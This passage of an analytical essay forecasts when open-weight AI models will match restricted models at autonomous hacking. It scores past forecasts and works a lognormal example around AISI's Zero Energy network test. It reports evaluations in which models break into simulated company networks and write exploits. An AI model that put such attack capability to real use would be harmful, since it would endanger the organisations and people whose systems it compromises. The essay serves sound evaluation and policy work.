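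The choice of index could have made the forecast count as correct. In October Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same index. Anyone who defined the frontier as the level of one leading American company could therefore have declared the forecast correct when the weights came out, a month early. Conversely, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 nearly closed the gap with Mythos Preview in writing exploits but only tied with Kimi K3 on the general index.

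A straight line is a poor model for a gap because a gap that falls by a fixed number of days each month eventually turns negative, which would put open-weight models in the lead. A gap that halves every year can shrink as visibly at first but never reaches zero.

### Booz Allen's six months

Of these forecasts, only the one from the consulting firm Booz Allen is still open. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a test of 18 models, nine American and nine Chinese, as unaided attackers on a defended company network. The firm based the scores on the models' actions recorded in the network's logs rather than the models' own claims. Half of each score came from how far the model got into the network and half from finding flaws in compiled software.

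Claude Mythos 5 scored 80 out of 100 and was the only model to take over the network from outside without a stolen password. Grok-4.5 came next with 49. Booz Allen forecast that "most models will arrive at this capability within the next 6 months". OODA Loop's *Companies Have 6 Months to Prepare for Automated Attacks* dates the announcement to 2 September, so the six months end on 2 March 2027.

The sentence leaves open which models it means and how much help they may have:

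- If the target is the network with a stolen password to start from, three models besides Mythos 5 had already taken control of it in the first round.
- If a model may use an attack harness, software that connects it to tools and keeps it on task, the forecast was partly true on the day it appeared. Claude Sonnet 5, ranked 15th with a score of 13, rivalled Mythos 5 once Booz Allen gave it a harness. The firm had not tried this with Chinese or open-weight models.
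- If the models must work alone and without a password, most of the other 17 can never qualify in their present form. A model does not improve after release unless its developer changes it, so only successors could make the forecast true.

The third reading fits the way Booz Allen presented its result. By 28 October, eight weeks into the 26-week forecast, Booz Allen (2026) had expanded the index to 30 models. Three of them, or 10 percent, had reached what it calls the autonomous frontier capability, up from about 6 percent at the start. "Most" would require 16. Progress can come in jumps, but on this reading the forecast looks likely to prove too fast. Some American models, including Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8, refused to carry out the attacks, and Booz Allen has not said whether a model that refuses can count as having reached the capability.

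One downloadable model would be enough to give the public access, so "most" is also the wrong threshold for judging it. The closest so far is GLM-5.3-Flash, which people can run on their own computers. It scored 70 on the network half of the test, compared with the highest American score of 86 and the previous Chinese best of 47.

The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* points out that Booz Allen released the index alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks, so it gains from alarm. The article also notes that the index left out Astra, a model OpenAI had just said had reached its critical threshold for cyber risk. The conflict of interest would matter more if the early results were running ahead of the forecast. Booz Allen's other predictions, such as previously unknown flaws becoming available "on demand" within months, have deadlines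 but no test for whether they came true.

### Which way the forecasts erred

| Forecast | Claim | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019 | Staged release would limit copies at first | Full-size copy after about 6 months | No date to score |
| Cottier, 2022 | Later models would be harder to replicate | GPT-4's lag was 16 months, against 23 for GPT-3 | Too slow by at least 7 months, if harder means slower |
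| Epoch AI, November 2024 | A gap of about a year, perhaps shrinking | 3.5 to 10 months, depending on the test | Too slow by 2 to 8.5 months |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Spread "will not be long" | 4.7 months for writing exploits | No date to score |
| CFR, 2026 | OpenAI about 6 months behind | A few weeks, or up to 4 months on a stricter test | Too slow by 2 to 5 months |
| IAPS, 2026 | Chinese models 7 months behind | 4.7 months for writing exploits | Too slow by 2.3 months |
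| Interconnects AI, spring 2026 | No open-weight Mythos in 2026 | GLM-5.3, late August | Too slow by at least 4 months |
| Dborin, about June 2026 | No gap on 3 December | 3.1 months | Too fast, final error unknown |
| Booz Allen, September 2026 | Most models match Mythos 5 by March 2027 | 3 of 30 by 28 October | Not yet due |

Five of the nine forecasts were too slow and one was too fast. This tally overstates how often forecasts are too slow, because a list drawn up soon after the forecasts will include more of those mistakes. A forecast of "not this year" fails the day a copy appears, while "within six months" cannot fail until the six months are over. Three of the forecasts are also related, since they concern the same few months of 2026 and would all have looked better if Z.ai had been slower.

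Even so, errors of two to eight months are large when the lags are only four to sixteen months. Two forecasts have no score because they lack a date, and for three others (Cottier's, CFR's and Booz Allen's) the choice of test changes the size of the error or even its direction.

### Forecasts of harm

The early warnings about GPT-2 also lacked dates. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI tool auto-generates fake news, bogus tweets, and plenty of gibberish*, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the team had quickly found it easy to generate malicious content. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI education group fast.ai, warned that such technology could fill the web with plausible prose that would "drown out all other speech". The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which quotes Howard, treats faked public agreement as a greater concern than spam.

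When OpenAI released the full model that November, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and had come to see unskilled attackers as a less immediate threat than it first thought. Five years later, in an essay quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), Clark compared the episode to financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right.

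Warnings about Mythos Preview were stronger. On 10 April Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. A day earlier the writer Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos", because attackers would have previously unknown exploits for nearly all software. Anthropic said the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

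Lambert collected these statements on 30 October to defend his claim from a few weeks earlier that releasing Mythos with open weights in April would have been more or less fine. Critics had told him that nobody serious had predicted a true disaster. His evidence for the claim was the quiet month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. He expected more incidents, but as "an acceleration" rather than "a step change in risk". He also accused the warnings' leading proponents of making a falsifiable prediction that current open-weight models would cripple computer infrastructure.

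The warnings and the evidence concern different events. Wiblin and Mowshowitz warned about criminals getting Mythos Preview in April, before defenders had used it. Criminals could not download a roughly equal model until late August, after Anthropic's partners had spent more than four months looking for flaws. A calm September could mean that the danger was always modest or that the head start worked. Slow patching makes the second explanation less likely, at least for software that volunteers maintain.

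A month was also too short to judge, because intruders hide and investigators need time to trace what they used. Google, for example, published its account of the DarkSword iPhone attacks about four and a half months after the earliest attack it found.

*Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists eight sets of serious flaws or incidents from about one week in October, affecting thousands of major sites. One was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites. Each had a severity rating of 9.2 out of 10, and The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that the developers had to schedule emergency fixes after details leaked. Another set, in Linux, became known because somebody posted the flaws in the wrong group chat.

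*GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting a critical GitLab flaw a day after its disclosure in September. By comparison, WannaCry struck 28 days after the leak of EternalBlue. *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an October flaw, rated at maximum severity, that could let an outsider run code without logging in on GitLab versions going back 12 years.

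An attacker tried to exploit the October flaw on the GitLab server of Alpine Linux, a widely used operating system. Alpine's maintainers rebuilt the server, then discovered that updating GitLab had not been enough. The flaw was in the programming language Ruby, and their copy of Ruby was still unpatched (The Hacker News, *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw*, 2026).

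These cases support part of each side's forecast. When a flaw survives for 12 years and then comes to light in the same weeks as many others, it suggests that people have started searching in new ways, but it is unclear whether they used open-weight models, closed ones or no AI at all. Lambert, who credits defenders with much of the surge, saw the strain on incident responders as a sign of "the system working". A large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that month did not change his mind, because that industry has a long history of thefts. Disclosures are a poor measure of harm, since reporting and fixing a flaw adds to the count but makes the software safer.

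By the end of October Lambert had softened his wording but had not changed sides. He wrote that "fine" still suited readers who had expected a difficult period but understated the trouble for everyone else, and that some of the people he had criticised deserved more credit for predicting an unstable era. He thought Mowshowitz's "chaos" was close to reasonable, though so far it had mostly affected companies that run large digital services. He also sees open models as a balance between attack and defence. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate its own break-in is one example that supports his view.

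In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe expects less spectacular harm. He describes attackers quietly finding new flaws to ease operations that people still direct, and running long romance and investment frauds with little supervision. He wants policymakers to stop concentrating on keeping the best models away from attackers. If he is right, whether infrastructure collapses would not settle the argument, and fraud losses would be a better measure than disclosed flaws. If investigators take as long as Google did with DarkSword, hidden intrusions that began with GLM-5.3 in September should become public in early 2027.

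## How to forecast the next lag, with a worked example

Several past forecasts could not be scored because they lacked a date or a parity test. A forecaster can avoid this by defining what would count as a result before choosing any number. The worked example uses a case that has just opened, and the task is to forecast when an open-weight model will complete Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network.

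### What the OpenAI models did

Zero Energy imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI did not plant a weak route for models to find, as it had in earlier networks such as The Last Ones, so a model has to discover one for itself, as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains.

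| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

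The network was easier to attack than a real company's in some ways. A setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, roughly that of an attacker with a foothold but no login credentials. Automated defences were running, but no security staff were watching. An open-weight model tested on the same network would have the same advantages, so they do not distort the comparison unless AISI changes them. AISI plans to do so in the next version, which will have separate tests for starting outside the network and starting with a foothold inside.

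### Fixing the dates and the test

The clock in this example starts on 1 December 2026, when AISI published the result, because that is the first public evidence that any model could do this. An earlier date could also be justified, because the lags used below start when a developer announced a model, and Mantell and Stewart were already listing scores for GPT-6 Astra on 23 October. Starting from that model's announcement would move every forecast date below at least 39 days earlier.

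The lag ends when a developer publishes the weights, not when AISI tests them. Outside evaluators took between about three weeks and two months to report on GLM-5.3, so the forecaster has to allow for a delay before anyone knows how long the lag was.

The number of successful runs the test requires also matters. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 72 percent chance of passing if it needs at least one success in twelve runs, but almost no chance if it must succeed every time, as the Astra models did. The example requires one success because an attacker can try more than once. If AISI retires the original network, the example uses the institute's foothold version as the test, because it more closely matches what the Astra models faced.

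### Fitting a curve to past lags

The forecaster then needs comparable cases. The example uses four well-known AI models whose developers kept the weights private until a rival published comparable ones. The lags were 16.3 months for GPT-4 and 4.3 for o1-preview (both from "Language models from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-R1"), 4.5 for DALL-E 2 (from the section on deepfakes), and 4.7 for Mythos Preview (from the section on exploit-writing models). Other cases fit this description, and adding them changes the answer, as the tests below show.

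A lag can't be shorter than zero if the restricted tool came first, and a few lags are much longer than the rest. A lognormal curve has this shape. It assumes that the logarithms of the lags follow the familiar bell curve, and it gives the chance that a public copy has appeared by time t as

F(t) = Φ((ln t − μ) / σ).

Here t is the number of months since the clock started, ln is the natural logarithm, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the logarithms of past lags. The median lag is e^μ, by which time half of such cases should have ended. Φ converts the result into a probability by giving the share of a standard bell curve that lies below it, which any spreadsheet can calculate.

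The natural logarithms of the four lags are 2.79, 1.46, 1.50 and 1.55, with an average of 1.83 and a standard deviation of 0.64. The median is therefore e^1.83, or about 6.2 months. The middle 80 percent of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its centre, so the 80 percent range is 6.2 months divided and multiplied by e^(1.28 × 0.64), or about 2.7 to 14 months.

Counting from 1 December 2026, the median date is early June 2027, and the range is late February 2027 to early February 2028. The chance of a public copy within 12 months is 85 percent. If a better source changes any of the four dates, the forecaster should recalculate μ and σ.

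The curve leaves out the possibility that Kimi K3.1 Pro can already complete the Zero Energy network, in which case the lag is already over. Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, and AISI has not reported testing it on that network. This possibility seems unlikely, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed and had been ahead of GLM-5.3 at writing exploits in August, but a careful forecaster would still give it a few percent.

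### Updating as time passes

Suppose that three months go by and no open-weight model has completed the network. The forecaster can now rule out every lag shorter than three months. If s is the time that has already passed, the chance of a copy by time t becomes

P(by t, given none by s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)).

Out of 1,000 imaginary tools that follow this curve, 130 would reach the public within three months and 847 within twelve. If no public copy has appeared after three months, the tool is one of the other 870. Of those, 717 would reach the public by month twelve, so the chance that this one does is 717 / 870, or 82 percent.

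The chance of meeting the 12-month deadline falls slowly at first, from 85 to 82 percent, and then to 71 percent if there is still no copy after six months. The expected date also moves later. The median wait is 6.2 months at the start. After three months without a copy, the median remaining wait is 3.9 months, and after a year it is still about 3.6, because a case that has lasted that long is probably one of the slow ones.

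The update is valid only if somebody has been testing for a copy. If AISI tested several strong open-weight models over three months and all of them failed, that is good evidence that no copy exists yet. If it tested none, there is almost no evidence either way, and the forecast should stay close to where it started.

### How far the answer moves

Mythos Preview's lag is the least certain of the four. It is 4.7 months if GLM-5.3 counts as its equal, as Fasano and colleagues judge. On Epoch AI's cyber index, the lag is at least 6.3 months, because GLM-5.3 scored 160 and GPT-5.5 scored 162, both below Mythos Preview's 165.

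A forecaster can include an open case, whose lag so far is only a minimum, by choosing the μ and σ that make the whole record most likely. Each finished case contributes the curve's probability density at its exact lag. Each open case contributes 1 − F(s), the probability of a lag at least as long as the time s that has already passed. The table shows the effect of this and other changes, with σ widened for small samples in the same way throughout.

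| Cases used | Median lag | Middle 80 percent | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original four | 6.2 months | 2.7 to 14 | 85% |
| Mythos Preview as a minimum of 6.3 months | 7.7 months | 3.1 to 19 | 74% |
| GPT-4 dropped | 4.5 months | 4.2 to 4.8 | Over 99% |
| Two open cases added | 9.1 months | 2.8 to 30 | 62% |
| GPT-3, VALL-E, Sora and Imagen added | 8.7 months | 3.8 to 20 | 69% |

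Dropping GPT-4 makes the forecast implausibly narrow. The other three lags happen to lie within two weeks of one another, so the curve shrinks to almost a single date in mid-April 2027. A forecaster might have a good reason to leave GPT-4 out, since open-weight developers were much weaker in 2023, but three similar lags aren't enough to justify a range two weeks wide.

The two open cases are Mythos 5, at more than 4 months, and the police version of GeoSpy that can name a building, at more than 22 months. Adding Mythos 5 alone would raise the median only to about 6.5 months, so most of the change comes from GeoSpy. It is debatable whether a photo location tool belongs in the comparison, but leaving it out because it is inconvenient would bias the forecast towards short lags. The forecaster should therefore choose the rule for including cases before seeing how each case changes the forecast.

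Gaps measured on cyber tasks avoid the problem of choosing cases, but they disagree with one another:

- In July AISI put open-weight models four months behind on short tasks and seven on simulated networks. Zero Energy is a network, so seven months, or early July 2027, is the better guide.
- On The Last Ones, the lag from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the weights of Kimi K3 was 111 days. The same lag would end on 22 March 2027. This is the closest match in kind, with the same institute and the same one-success test, but it is a single case on a much easier network.
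- Zero Energy is a private test, and *How far behind are open models* found open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks, few of which concerned hacking. That would mean August to October 2027.

These estimates range from March to October 2027, and the medians in the table range from April to September. The choice of evidence therefore moves the expected date by about half a year.

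### Why the range is too narrow

The range of 2.7 to 14 months ignores the uncertainty in μ and σ, which are estimated from only four cases. The usual confidence interval for σ runs from about 0.4 to 2.4. With σ at 2.4, the middle 80 percent of lags would run from about nine days to more than ten years.

The standard correction for a small sample replaces the bell curve with Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails, and adds the uncertainty in the average. With four cases, this raises the multiplier from 1.28 to about 1.83. The median stays at 6.2 months, but the middle 80 percent now runs from 1.9 to 20 months, and the chance of a copy within 12 months falls from 85 to 79 percent. If no copy has appeared after three months, the chance of one by month 12 is 73 percent instead of 82.

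Even this is probably too confident. The correction assumes that the cases are independent draws from one unchanging process, but they were picked from a list of famous models, mostly after their lags had ended, and famous models may attract faster imitators. The four models also do very different things, from drawing pictures to breaking into software. None of the four cases involved a test like Zero Energy, in which a model must plan for hours without help, and open-weight models have been weakest at such long attacks.

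### Trends and expert judgement

A forecaster can extend a trend instead of comparing old cases. On Epoch AI's cyber index, the top closed-model score rose from 157 in March to 171 by 23 October, about two points a month. The open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 160, 11 points below GPT-6 Astra's 171. If open-weight models also improve by two points a month, they will reach 171 about five and a half months after GLM-5.3's release, in mid-February 2027. At half that rate, they will reach it in late July.

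The extrapolation is uncertain because some scores rest on only a few tests, as Mantell and Stewart warn, and because nobody knows what score a model needs to complete Zero Energy. The threshold could be well below 171, since AISI has tested only three models and has not found the weakest one that succeeds.

A trend works best when evaluators have measured the same thing many times and both sides release models often. It then shows a change of pace that old cases would hide. It does badly after a sudden jump, such as the one in April 2026, and when extended too far, as with the straight line that predicted no gap on 3 December.

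Experts forecast better than a curve does when they know something that is not yet in the data. In July, for example, Moonshot had announced that it would publish Kimi K3's weights at the end of the month, so anyone who knew this could forecast the release date far more accurately. Knowing that a developer plans to withhold a model, or that a law is about to take effect, helps in the same way.

Experts forecast less accurately when progress is faster than they are used to. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote of Zero Energy that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted by Constantin), even though AISI had built the network and had the best data on what models could do. Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year.

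It makes sense to start with the comparable cases, adjust for the trend, and let expert judgement change the result only when the expert can name the fact behind it. Excluding the version without GPT-4, the chances within 12 months in the table average about 73 percent, and the t distribution gives 79 percent. The forecast could be higher because the measured cyber gaps all point to a copy within 10 months, or lower because developers may decide to withhold a model this capable. A forecast of 75 percent by 1 December 2027, with a median of about seven months, is reasonable on this evidence.

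### Wording and scoring the forecast

The question could read: "By 1 December 2027, will anyone have published the weights of an AI model that AISI reports, by 1 March 2028, to have compromised Zero Energy without human help in at least one of up to twelve runs?" The extra three months give AISI time for testing. If AISI tests no leading open-weight model in that period, the question should be void, because otherwise the forecaster would be predicting AISI's timetable as much as the spread of the ability.

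The forecaster should also record the date of the forecast, the source of each lag and any later changes. AISI has published a technical report on Zero Energy, so the question might require evaluators to check whether a successful model learned about the network during training.

Averaged over several forecasts, the squared difference that forecasting sites use is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

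where N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is its outcome, 1 or 0. A person who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. A forecast of 75 percent scores 0.06 if the weights appear in time and 0.56 if they do not.

Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance is 75 percent, a forecaster who says 75 percent can expect a score of 0.19. One who exaggerates to 95 percent can expect a worse score of 0.23, because the heavy penalty for the occasional miss outweighs the small gain from the hits.

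Asking about several deadlines reveals more than asking about one. The table compares two of the curves above, assuming the weights appear eight months after the start.

| Deadline | Forecast from the original four cases | Forecast without GPT-4 | Copy by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13% | 0% | No |
| 6 months | 48% | 100% | No |
| 12 months | 85% | 100% | Yes |
| 24 months | 98% | 100% | Yes |
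| Brier score | 0.07 | 0.25 | |

The narrow curve was right about three of the four deadlines but scored no better than a constant forecast of 50 percent, because it put 100 percent on the wrong outcome for the other deadline.

The forecaster should score each deadline only when it arrives, even if a copy has appeared earlier. Otherwise the early results would favour forecasts of fast spread, as the tally of past forecasts did. Because all four scores depend on one lag, they are not independent tests of the forecaster's skill. Measuring that skill would take dozens of questions about different tools, including some from developers who publish quickly and some from developers who never publish.
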